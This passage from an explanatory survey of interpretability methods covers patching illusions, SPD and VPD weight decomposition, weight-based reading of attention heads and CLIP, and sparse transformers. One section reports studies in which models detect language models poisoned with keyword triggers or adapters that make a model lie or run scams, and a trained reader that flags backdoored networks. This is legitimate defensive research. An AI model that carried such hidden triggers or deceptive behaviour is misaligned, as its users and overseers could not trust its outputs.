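Vague explanations also pass the test. If a researcher claims only that the output depends on the whole input, x can be swapped only with itself, so nothing changes. A false explanation can also pass if D doesn't distinguish it from the true one. The toy network copies x1, but if x1 and x2 are always equal in D, the claim that it copies x2 passes perfectly, because any two inputs in D that agree on x2 also agree on x1.

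The researcher must also decide whether to resample irrelevant parts together, from one other input, or separately, from different ones. If two supposedly irrelevant parts add t and −t to the output, where t varies from input to input, their contributions still cancel when the parts are resampled together, but usually not when they are resampled separately. Redwood considered both tests reasonable, but for slightly different hypotheses. By default, it resampled irrelevant parts together when they fed into the same node of the diagram.

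### A direction that only seems to carry a feature

Cancellation causes more trouble when researchers change only one direction in a part's activations. Activation patching runs a model on one prompt with some activations copied from another. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after we copy a part's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that part probably helps to recall where landmarks are. Subspace patching copies only the component along a direction v of length 1:

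- patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Here act_B is the activation on prompt B, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on the two prompts extend along v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can produce an illusion. For example, a layer might have two neurons, of which only the second affects the output. Its activations are (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first neuron distinguishes the prompts but is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, since it is 0 on both prompts.

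If we copy both neurons from prompt A, we get (1, 0) and the output doesn't change. Now suppose we patch only along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). The projections are p_A = 0.71 and p_B = −0.71, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1). The second neuron has gone from 0 to 1 and the output changes, as if the diagonal carried the difference between the prompts.

Researchers often find such directions by using gradient descent to search for the one that changes the output most reliably, and this search can find an illusory one. Makelov and colleagues found an illusory direction in GPT-2's name task, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They expect illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of a circuit. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream that held up under further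 tests, so they think subspace patching can still be useful.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another reading of the same arithmetic, in which the diagonal and the direction at right angles to it both carry the feature, but their effects cancel unless a patch changes only one of them. On prompt A, the diagonal adds 0.5 to the second neuron and the other direction subtracts 0.5. On prompt B, the signs are reversed. They find it implausible that so many layers contain such cancelling pairs.

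Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The two sides disagree partly about what it means to carry a feature, and both readings of the two-neuron example predict the same result for every patch. Someone who wants to know what the layer normally does should say that it does nothing, because the effects cancel on every ordinary input. Someone who plans to steer the model along the diagonal needs to know that this will work. Patching the whole layer as well is a sensible precaution, because if one direction has a large effect and the whole layer has none, something in the layer is cancelling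 that effect.

### Removing one part or both

Suppose two parts that we think are unneeded contribute +3 and −3 to an output. Removing only the first lowers the output by 3, and removing only the second raises it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so if we tested only that, we might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

We can also remove parts partially by multiplying the first contribution by a mask m1 and the second by a mask m2, where 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it. The output then changes by 3 × m1 − 3 × m2. If we choose both masks at random between 0 and 1, the change averages zero and its square averages 1.5. In the worst case, with one mask at 1 and the other at 0, the square is 9.

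| Test | Masks | Squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Random masks | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1.5 on average |
| Worst case | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 9 |

Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, has gradually moved from the first kind of test towards the last.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a method known as SPD, which writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

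- W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with a read direction V and outputs a write direction U multiplied by the result. A matrix can have more terms than rows or columns, which lets the method separate features in superposition. In an earlier version of parameter decomposition, each part was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to guess how many parts an input uses.

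A sum like this can be made in endless ways. To choose among them, SPD looks for parts of which few are needed on any one input. For each part c and input x, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. The importance limits how far a test may remove the part:

- m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) × r_c, where r_c is any number from 0 to 1

A part with importance 1 always has mask 1, so it is left unchanged. A part with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, and one with importance 0.4 can have any mask from 0.4 to 1. Multiplying each part by its mask gives new weights W′, and the network with these weights should have nearly the same output as the original for every choice of r. In the example with +3 and −3, neither part can have importance 0, even though removing both is harmless.

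Nobody can check every choice of r, so SPD draws it at random. Training minimises the sum of four quantities, three of them weighted by adjustable coefficients:

- the squared difference between W and the sum of its parts
- the error in the output when random masks apply to all layers at once
- the same error when random masks apply to one layer at a time
- the sparsity loss, which is the sum of g_c(x)^p over all parts, for some positive p

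Without the sparsity loss, every part could have importance 1 and nothing would ever be removed.

SPD did well on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers thought they knew. One network stored five features in two dimensions. SPD had 20 possible parts available but used five, one per feature, and left the others close to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. SPD split that layer into only two parts, because extra parts could not make the sum sparser and still add up to the original weights. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into ever narrower features, much as in Apollo Research's example of a layer that rotates points.

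The correct answer was not always known beforehand. One network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The earlier decomposition method split its output matrix into about 100 mechanisms, while SPD treated it as a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect, and they now think the earlier one came from a badly chosen setting. They have good reasons, including a closer match to the original weights, but this network can't fully test SPD because SPD's own result helped them decide which answer was right.

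### Choosing the changes that do the most damage

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the approach to a complete language model and found that random masks were not enough. When they trained a decomposition with random masks only, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their new method, called VPD, includes that optimiser in the training. It starts from some masks and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction increases the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, always within the limits that the causal importances set. The decomposition then learns to withstand these masks. The loss has five terms:

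- 0.5 × worst-case error
- 0.5 × random-mask error
- β₁ × sparsity, the sum of g^p over all parts, averaged over tokens
- β₂ × frequency, the average of g^p × log₂(1 + the sum of g^p for that part over the batch), also summed over parts
- β₃ × remainder, the squared size of whatever the parts leave out of the weights

During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which makes the sparsity term more like a count of the parts in use. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the term when p is 2, but about 0.4 when p is 0.4.

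The loss includes a frequency term because one rank-one part can do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a part is fully needed on 500 tokens in a batch, 250 for each job. The sparsity term is 500 whether one part does both jobs or two parts do one each. The frequency term is about 4,480 for the single part and 3,990 in total for the two, so training favours the split.

The parts and the remainder always add up exactly to the original weights. The remainder always has importance 0, and the optimiser can also remove some or all of it, which makes useful computation less likely to end up there.

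Bushnaq and colleagues also explain that they require parts to be removable in any combination to rule out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have a separate part for every training input, built to give the model's output on that input and marked as unneeded on all others. It would perfectly pass a test that keeps only the needed part, despite having nothing to do with how the network works. If the test can also switch on other inputs' parts, they interfere and the output is wrong.

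The requirement should also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains input x1 and another explains x2, a network that keeps both sets should still give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then build up from single prompts towards a general account of the model. Without the requirement, the parts kept for one input might change the output on the other.

But requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 circuits are inactive on some input, but superposition makes half of them add 0.1 to the output and half subtract 0.1. These contributions cancel, and random masks typically move the output by about 0.3. An optimiser that removes only the negative ones moves it by 5. Few people would want an explanation of this input to include all 100 circuits.

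For this reason, the optimiser can't tailor its masks to one input. In evaluation, it has to find a single set of masks that does damage across a whole batch of text. In training, it keeps a set of masks from one batch to the next, making three small adjustments on each. Both constraints favour masks that exploit a systematic fault over ones that happen to line up the noise on a single sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest basing the standard on changes people might want to make. For example, someone might remove every part that matters for biology and expect the model to behave normally on other subjects.

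### How well it worked on a language model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on text from the Pile. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which contain about 28 million parameters, but not the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. They allowed for 38,912 parts, and the finished decomposition used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 parts had an importance above zero on each token.

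| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original reached this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Models improve slowly late in training, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is substantial. As the last column shows, the version with only the needed parts predicts text about as well as the original did about one eighth of the way through training.

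The worst-case results are much weaker. A search for bad masks, which could alter only the supposedly unneeded parts, raised the KL divergence from the original model to 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives about 67. The decomposition holds up under a short search but not a long one, so it can't support a claim that the unneeded parts are harmless in every combination. Some of this damage may come from the search lining up noise, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

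VPD also shares one of the weaknesses of zero ablation. It works on weights, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement activation, but a mask still shrinks a part towards zero, which may produce activations far from those that later layers normally receive. Removing one part in the last attention layer made performance collapse. Bushnaq and colleagues think this part mostly sets the typical size of the activations that later parts receive, much like a constant. Removing the layer's other output parts from the graph for one prediction lowered the probability of the right answer only from 0.547 to 0.498.

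### Six parts or 150

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after the prompt "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched the same decomposition twice for the parts behind this prediction. In one search, the parts only had to produce "her" with everything else removed. In the other, they had to produce it under random and worst-case masks on everything else.

| Search | Parts kept | "her", others removed | "her", random masks | "her", worst-case masks |
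|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others removed | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and worst-case masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to interpret. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last layer's attention. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. This interpretation also fits a new prompt, since the same six parts predict "her" after "The lady lost". Six parts found in the same way for "The prince lost" are less specific to one gender, and they predict "his" even on the princess prompt. This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and that "princess" has to override it.

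All of this seems true of the model, and nearly all of the six parts belong to the two strongest pathways in the larger graph. But they leave out whatever stops the model from predicting something else. With the other pathways removed, nothing competes with "her", so its probability rises well above the original 0.586. When the optimiser switches some of those pathways back on, "her" almost disappears. Random masks did not reveal the problem. A third search with only random masks kept 14 parts that failed the worst-case test just as badly.

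A second prompt shows how an easy test can identify the wrong parts. The model has to close an angle bracket after the letters u and v, and it gives the right answer a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant output parts of the second attention layer from the original model lowers this to 0.015, so the layer clearly matters. Removing them from the graph under worst-case masks lowers the probability to a similar 0.021. But if everything outside the graph is removed instead, the probability stays at about 1 even without these parts, and the layer looks irrelevant.

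Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research on circuits, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing or replacing everything else at once. Circuits in earlier studies may have done badly on new prompts partly because they were incomplete in this way. A circuit that gives the answer a higher probability than the whole model does is suspect, like the XOR circuits that outperformed their network.

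Even the larger graph, with 150 parts, leaves out things that can affect the answer. Worst-case masks still reduce the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 after only four steps of searching. The graph is also hard to follow for a single pronoun, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced its two main pathways without trying to explain the rest. A person who wants to know roughly why the model says "her" would learn more from the six parts, but being sure that nothing else can affect the answer requires at least the 150.

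### Against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of the model with transcoders and compared the result with VPD. VPD kept the loss lower for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. But this measure favors VPD, which is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer separately.

VPD's lead disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. Transcoders with 16 active features per layer then raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with up to 0.42 for VPD. During this training, each transcoder received the original model's activations. When each instead received the output of the transcoders before it, including their errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings. The transcoders had apparently learned to work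 under one set of conditions rather than learning what each layer does. This matters when a safety claim has to hold in conditions that differ from training.

VPD also didn't split features when given more capacity. With eight times the capacity, it used about as many parts as before, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. In the smaller transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

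Transcoders found the same features more consistently than VPD did. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated each method with different random seeds and measured the average cosine similarity between the closest matches. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81, and VPD's read and write directions scored about 0.5. Whole rank-one parts scored 0.28, compared with 0.01 for random starting points. Transcoders trained on the final output also scored below 0.5, so the training goal probably explains much of the gap. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, no single decomposition can be called the network's mechanisms, and a claim that rests on one part should hold across seeds.

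### Rewriting one part by hand

If a part's description is correct, changing the part should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the third MLP layer that are active almost only at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced the write direction of one part with a multiple of the direction that makes the model predict "o", so that every emoticon would become a surprised face. They kept the read direction because the model still had to distinguish colons in emoticons from other colons.

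The edit worked, with some side effects on other tokens. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the weights, to make the same change. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons, but more across the whole dataset. One trained on 947 examples had fewer in both places. They say they picked a task that suited the method, and that the edit may be most useful where labelled examples are scarce.

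The edit had little effect elsewhere, which is some evidence that the part detects emoticons. It is weaker evidence about what the part originally wrote, because a strong enough signal towards "o" will produce an "o" regardless of what the part wrote before. Makelov and colleagues showed that rank-one changes to a model's weights can make it state a new fact by activating a dormant pathway, even if the model never stored the old fact there.

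### What still depends on the data

VPD searches for the worst masks, but it doesn't search for the worst inputs. The quantity that its optimiser maximises is

- max over r of the average of KL(f(x | W), f(x | W′)), with x drawn from the dataset

so the test is worst-case for changes to the parts and average-case for text. Training used about 13 billion tokens. A behaviour that appears once in a billion tokens would come up about 13 times, and one that the dataset never triggers would not come up at all.

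Suppose the model has a mechanism that responds only to a phrase missing from the dataset. On all the available text, removing it would do no damage, whatever other parts were removed with it, so its importance would be 0 everywhere. The decomposition can't lose the mechanism's weights, since everything still adds up to the original, but nothing makes it collect them in one part. They might be scattered over many parts that have other functions, or left in the remainder, which the method always treats as unneeded.

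A trained network predicts the importances. SPD used a tiny network for each part, but VPD uses a single transformer that reads activations from every layer. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers can check its predictions on familiar text by applying the masks. But it may be wrong about which parts the model needs on very different text, and they would have to run the model on that text to find out.

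Researchers also use data when they interpret the parts. Reversing the signs of both U and V leaves a rank-one part unchanged, so the weights don't show whether the number it computes from its input is usually positive or negative. For the emoticon part, this number was negative on emoticons, so Bushnaq and colleagues had to write the opposite of the "o" direction to make "o" more likely. Without traces, they could easily have made "o" less likely instead.

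They had the same problem with attention, where VPD's parts usually span several heads. They used the weights to calculate how strongly each query part interacts with each key part at different distances between tokens, and took only the signs from recorded activations. One pair interacted most strongly at short distances in several heads, which suggested that it makes the model attend to recent tokens. The model's traces confirmed this when they removed the query part, because attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them.

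Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that researchers could save computation by decomposing a model on a chosen subset of the data, which would recover only the parts that matter for that subset. This could also help researchers study a rare behaviour, since they could fill the dataset with inputs that trigger it, but they would first need to know some of those inputs.

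## How much can be read from the weights without running the model?

VPD splits the weights into parts, but it needs a lot of text to find them. Other researchers are trying to do without the text. If they succeed, it will no longer matter which behaviours a dataset leaves out.

### An attention head as a table of word pairs

An attention head selects earlier tokens to attend to and copies information from them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that each of these operations depends on a product of two weight matrices. The query and key matrices multiply to give W_QK, which determines how strongly one token attends to another. The value and output matrices multiply to give W_VO, which turns the activations at the attended token into what the head adds to the residual stream. Only these products affect what the head does, so doubling every value weight and halving every output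 weight changes nothing.

W_VO maps one list of unnamed activations to another. To get to words, researchers multiply it by E, which contains the model's vector for each token, and by U, which converts the residual stream into scores for the next token:

- M = E × W_VO × U

The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" estimates how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France". If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each head's table has 2.5 billion entries.

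Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched these tables for known relations using a method they call MAPS. To find heads that map countries to capitals, they took a list of pairs and calculated how often the capital was among the ten highest scores in its country's row (the top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). A head passes if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs. A token chosen at random from 50,000 would be in the top ten only 0.02% of the time.

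They scored the heads of six models on 20 relations without running any of the models. To check the scores, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and calculated the same score from each head's actual output. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the two scores across heads was 0.85 for capitals and 0.86 for past tenses. For the last letter of a word it was only 0.36, but it rose to 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself. Some heads evidently do different things depending on the context, which M doesn't include.

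In one model, removing the country-to-capital heads that MAPS had picked out lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The heads for comparatives such as "faster" were less specialised, since removing them also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%.

Searching for a fixed list of relations finds only those relations, so Elhelo and Geva also looked for the tokens whose vectors W_VO enlarges most and had GPT-4o describe the strongest pairs for those tokens. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. These patterns included an operation that turns "day" into "month" and "month" into "year".

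M is computed as if each head received plain token vectors, but in later layers the residual stream at "France" also contains whatever earlier layers have added. M also leaves out W_QK, so it doesn't show when the head attends to "France". A table without any worrying pairs would therefore be weak evidence that a head is harmless.

### Layers with an exact decomposition

MLPs are harder to analyze this way because each neuron applies a further function to its weighted sum of the inputs. A ReLU neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, so no single matrix describes a layer of these neurons. In an ICLR 2025 paper, Pearce and colleagues instead studied models with bilinear layers, where each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input and applies no further function.

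Choose a direction in the layer's output, and write c_a for the weight of neuron a in that direction. The output along it is

- Σ c_a (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀQx

Every term multiplies two inputs together, so the expression is a quadratic form and one symmetric matrix Q can hold all its coefficients. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e_i with eigenvalues λ_i, and these split the output into squares:

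- xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Take a neuron that outputs 2·x1·x2. Its Q has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. One eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 1, and the other is (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −1. This gives

- 2·x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²) / 2

For the inputs 3 and 4, the right-hand side is (49 − 1) / 2 = 24, which matches the left-hand side. The first square raises the output when the inputs have the same sign, and the second lowers it when their signs differ.

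The decomposition is exact for every input, whereas a formula fitted to traces may hold only on the data. If x1 and x2 were always equal in the data, as in the earlier toy network, x1² + x2² would fit the traces equally well, but on (1, −1) it gives 2 and the neuron outputs −2. The eigenvalues also bound the output between −1 and 1 for any input of length 1 or less.

As with interference weights, a large eigenvalue doesn't make a direction important, because inputs may barely extend along it, and we need data to check whether they do. Depth is a bigger obstacle. Two bilinear layers in a row produce fourth powers of the input, and twenty produce powers up to about a million. Nobody has an equally tidy decomposition for these higher powers. Developers would also have to train their models with bilinear layers from the start.

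### Directions in an image model

W_VO is already linear, so attention heads need no redesign. Gentile and colleagues split it by singular value decomposition in CLIP's image encoder:

- W_VO = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each term is a rank-one part, as in VPD, with read direction u, write direction v and strength σ. There is normally only one such decomposition if the read directions must be perpendicular to each other and the write directions must be too. This requirement replaces the data that VPD uses to choose among decompositions. It may be the wrong requirement, because features in superposition are not perpendicular, and a set of 64 perpendicular directions has too few for more than 64 features to each get their own.

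Gentile and colleagues analysed the last four of the encoder's 24 layers, which contain 4,096 write directions. They described each direction with a few phrases, chosen to match it and to resemble one another. For one direction, the phrases were "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it apparently stands for things that come in twos.

As a test, the researchers edited the model to ignore backgrounds in Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds outside their natural habitats. A language model picked out the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, and the researchers set the σ of each direction to zero. The table gives the accuracy on all pictures and on the worst-scoring group.

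| Version of CLIP | All pictures | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations on images | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions removed, chosen from weights | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Reading the weights thus worked slightly better than using images, perhaps because it allowed a finer edit. Another edit achieved much less. It was meant to suppress concepts such as nudity and violence so that the model would retrieve safe material even for an unsafe query. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images. Safe-CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained for this purpose, scored 46.3% and 62.3%.

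They had more success finding what fine-tuning had changed, by decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after further training on a narrow topic. For a model fine-tuned on pictures of flowers, the strongest directions were matched with phrases such as "alpine flowers", and most directions fitted the topic. An auditor without the fine-tuning data could learn something from this, although nobody had tried to disguise the topic here.

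### One weight at a time

OpenAI has trained transformers in which about 99% of the weights are zero, hoping that the few remaining connections would be easier to understand. This sparsity makes the models much less capable. In t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, Leo Gao of OpenAI estimates that such a model is at most as capable as GPT-1, released in 2018, though nobody had compared the two directly.

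In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights in weight-sparse transformers. Their method used data from the first step. They set a weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model read those passages and proposed 100 short Python functions, each specifying the tokens on which the weight matters. For one weight, these were tokens near speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

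To score a function, they restored the weight only on the tokens the function selects, and then only on the other tokens. For example, the loss might be 3.000 with the weight and 3.010 without it. If restoring the weight on the selected tokens lowers the loss to 3.001, those tokens account for 90% of the effect. If restoring it on the other tokens lowers the loss only to 3.009, they account for 10%. The score is the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second, which is 0.90 here. A function passes if it scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all tokens. Without that limit, a function that selects every token would score 1.

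The table shows how many of the sampled non-zero MLP weights passed, first on the text used to write the function, then on new text, and finally under a stricter test that required a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
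| Ordinary model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strict test, but 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model did not pass. A function that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight does in those cases. As with VPD, a weight that affected only a phrase missing from the text would look useless.

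### Giving the weights to a language model

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks as plain numbers and say what the networks did. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiments over three days in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks that play simple games on a 10 × 10 grid. Both models named the right game in all 12 attempts, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix.

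Most of the information was in the first layer. If nothing ever appears in a grid cell, the weights from that cell keep their small starting values. The sizes of the weights therefore show where objects appeared during training, which a person can also see by plotting them. Goworek and colleagues trained one network briefly on Whac-A-Mole, and training used only six of the nine holes. Astra found exactly those six without using any data, so it recovered part of the training data from the weights.

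In games the researchers had set up themselves, Astra got the layout right but usually missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole with the "no-op" action, but Astra inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them. In another game, a spaceship fires at a falling asteroid, and Astra did not identify the ship as the source of the shots. In a shooting game, it did better in one of three attempts. It reasoned that if the player never leaves the middle row, "up" and "down" must have strong weights for some reason other than movement, and guessed that they fire.

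Networks that someone has designed are much easier to read. Astra wrote a network for the game Breakout in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. Astra and Claude then separately translated the network into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Nobody has shown anything similar for a trained network of that size.

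Ahmed saw the same contrast between simple statistics and longer calculations. From running averages stored in one network, Claude correctly worked out that training had stopped after about three steps. The software keeps 90% of the old average at each step, and several values were near 0.9³, or 0.729. For another network, Claude looked at 10 of the 78 hidden units and argued that the network's evidence came mostly from the top of the image, but a calculation over all 78 put the peak in the second row. When given scrambled weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

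Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could tell which of two language models, each with 190 million parameters, had been poisoned to write gibberish whenever it sees a certain keyword. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison was present throughout training, and in seven of ten when it was added by extra training afterwards. Guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time. For small add-ons that make a model lie or run a scam, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 runs. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, although the runs reused just four add-ons. When the add-on instead contained a hidden trigger, Astra scored 13 and 17 out of 32 at two levels of reasoning effort.

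Even when Astra chose correctly, it never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. Its main clue in the first task was that some rare tokens had trained vectors in only one of the models. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish in the poisoned examples.

Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to read weights. When it had to simulate a whole MLP in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring the MLP's weights. Its accuracy rose to 99% when ordinary code handled everything except the multiplications by weight matrices. To detect backdoors, they instead trained a reader on about 4,400 small networks with deliberate but harmless defects. Although this reader had never seen a backdoor, it separated networks with standard backdoors from clean ones with an AUC of 0.93.

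In a broader test, the reader's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 across four kinds of backdoor. A hand-made statistic did better on the standard kind, at 0.93, but fell to 0.45 on a fainter one. The reader also depends on data. It is trained on networks instead of texts, and it does worse on backdoors unlike any it was trained on. To catch 94% of the standard backdoors, it had to flag 20% of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had such backdoors, the reader would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 200 clean networks.

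### Describing a feature by what it promotes

Some methods run the model only a little. As with the neuron for "John", a feature's effect on the output can explain it better than the inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to describe this effect. The first, which takes less compute, multiplies the feature's direction by U and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second makes the feature artificially strong while the model runs on 32 short passages from the Pile, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

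Each description was tested on both the feature's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, each written with a different feature strengthened, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Descriptions based on activating inputs generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points.

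Combining the approaches usually worked best. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition but promoted words about war. Together, these suggest that the feature relates to trade wars and bidding wars, which neither observation shows alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used descriptions of effects to find inputs that activate some "dead" features, those that no text in a dataset had activated. This is useful for safety because a feature for a rare behaviour might look dead in any ordinary dataset. But the features usually came from sparse autoencoders, so a behaviour missing from an autoencoder's training text may have no feature to describe.

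### Which directions does a model react to?

A test of whether a direction is a feature at all would be better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for one in how models react to small disturbances. A model that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them, so it should react less to a disturbance in an arbitrary direction than to one along a feature.

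They turned the activations at an early layer gradually towards a chosen direction, keeping their length the same, and measured the change near the end of the model. The change stays close to zero at first and then grows. They recorded the angle at which it passed a threshold, for two directions separately and for mixtures of the two. Let s1 and s2 be the parts of the push along each direction, measured in units of the push that direction needs by itself. The threshold then lies where

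- s1^p + s2^p = 1

and the researchers fitted the exponent p. When p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, and a mixture works as well as a pure direction. For an even mixture, the push must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 when p is 2, about 1.05 when p is 2.3, and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.30 |
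| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions found by maximising the model's reaction | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The effect is small, since at p = 2.3 a mixture needs a push only about 5% larger. But for matched prompts it appeared in all six models tested, and p fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, and using slightly wrong directions reduced it to between 2.3 and 2.6. The true features of language models might therefore have a higher p than any direction in the table.

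There is also an argument that p must exceed 2. With p = 2, the reaction is a quadratic form, like the output of a bilinear layer, and has no more eigenvectors than the layer has dimensions, so it can't favour the much larger number of features that superposition requires.

Heimersheim considers this approach close to data-free, because it tests what the model treats as special rather than what is common in some text. The experiments used 30 five-token prompts, and the results barely changed when these came from Chinese Wikipedia or computer code. But most of the candidate directions came from data. Searching directly for directions with a high p would avoid this reliance on data, but preliminary attempts found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

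One possible reason is that a dictionary of merged directions could pass the test as easily as the true features. In Apollo Research's example, the model's features are blue, red, square and circle. If p is 3 for these features, the formula implies that an even mixture of blue and red needs a push 12% larger than either alone. The same calculation for the merged directions "blue square" and "red circle" also gives 12%.

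Other researchers doubted that the method would find a model's true features, as opposed to some useful signal about them. One pointed out that these features may not be directions in the activations, and cited Apollo's arguments. Heimersheim replied that those arguments count mostly against learning features from a dataset. That reply seems right for the rotated curve, where the data causes the problem, but less so for the merged objects.

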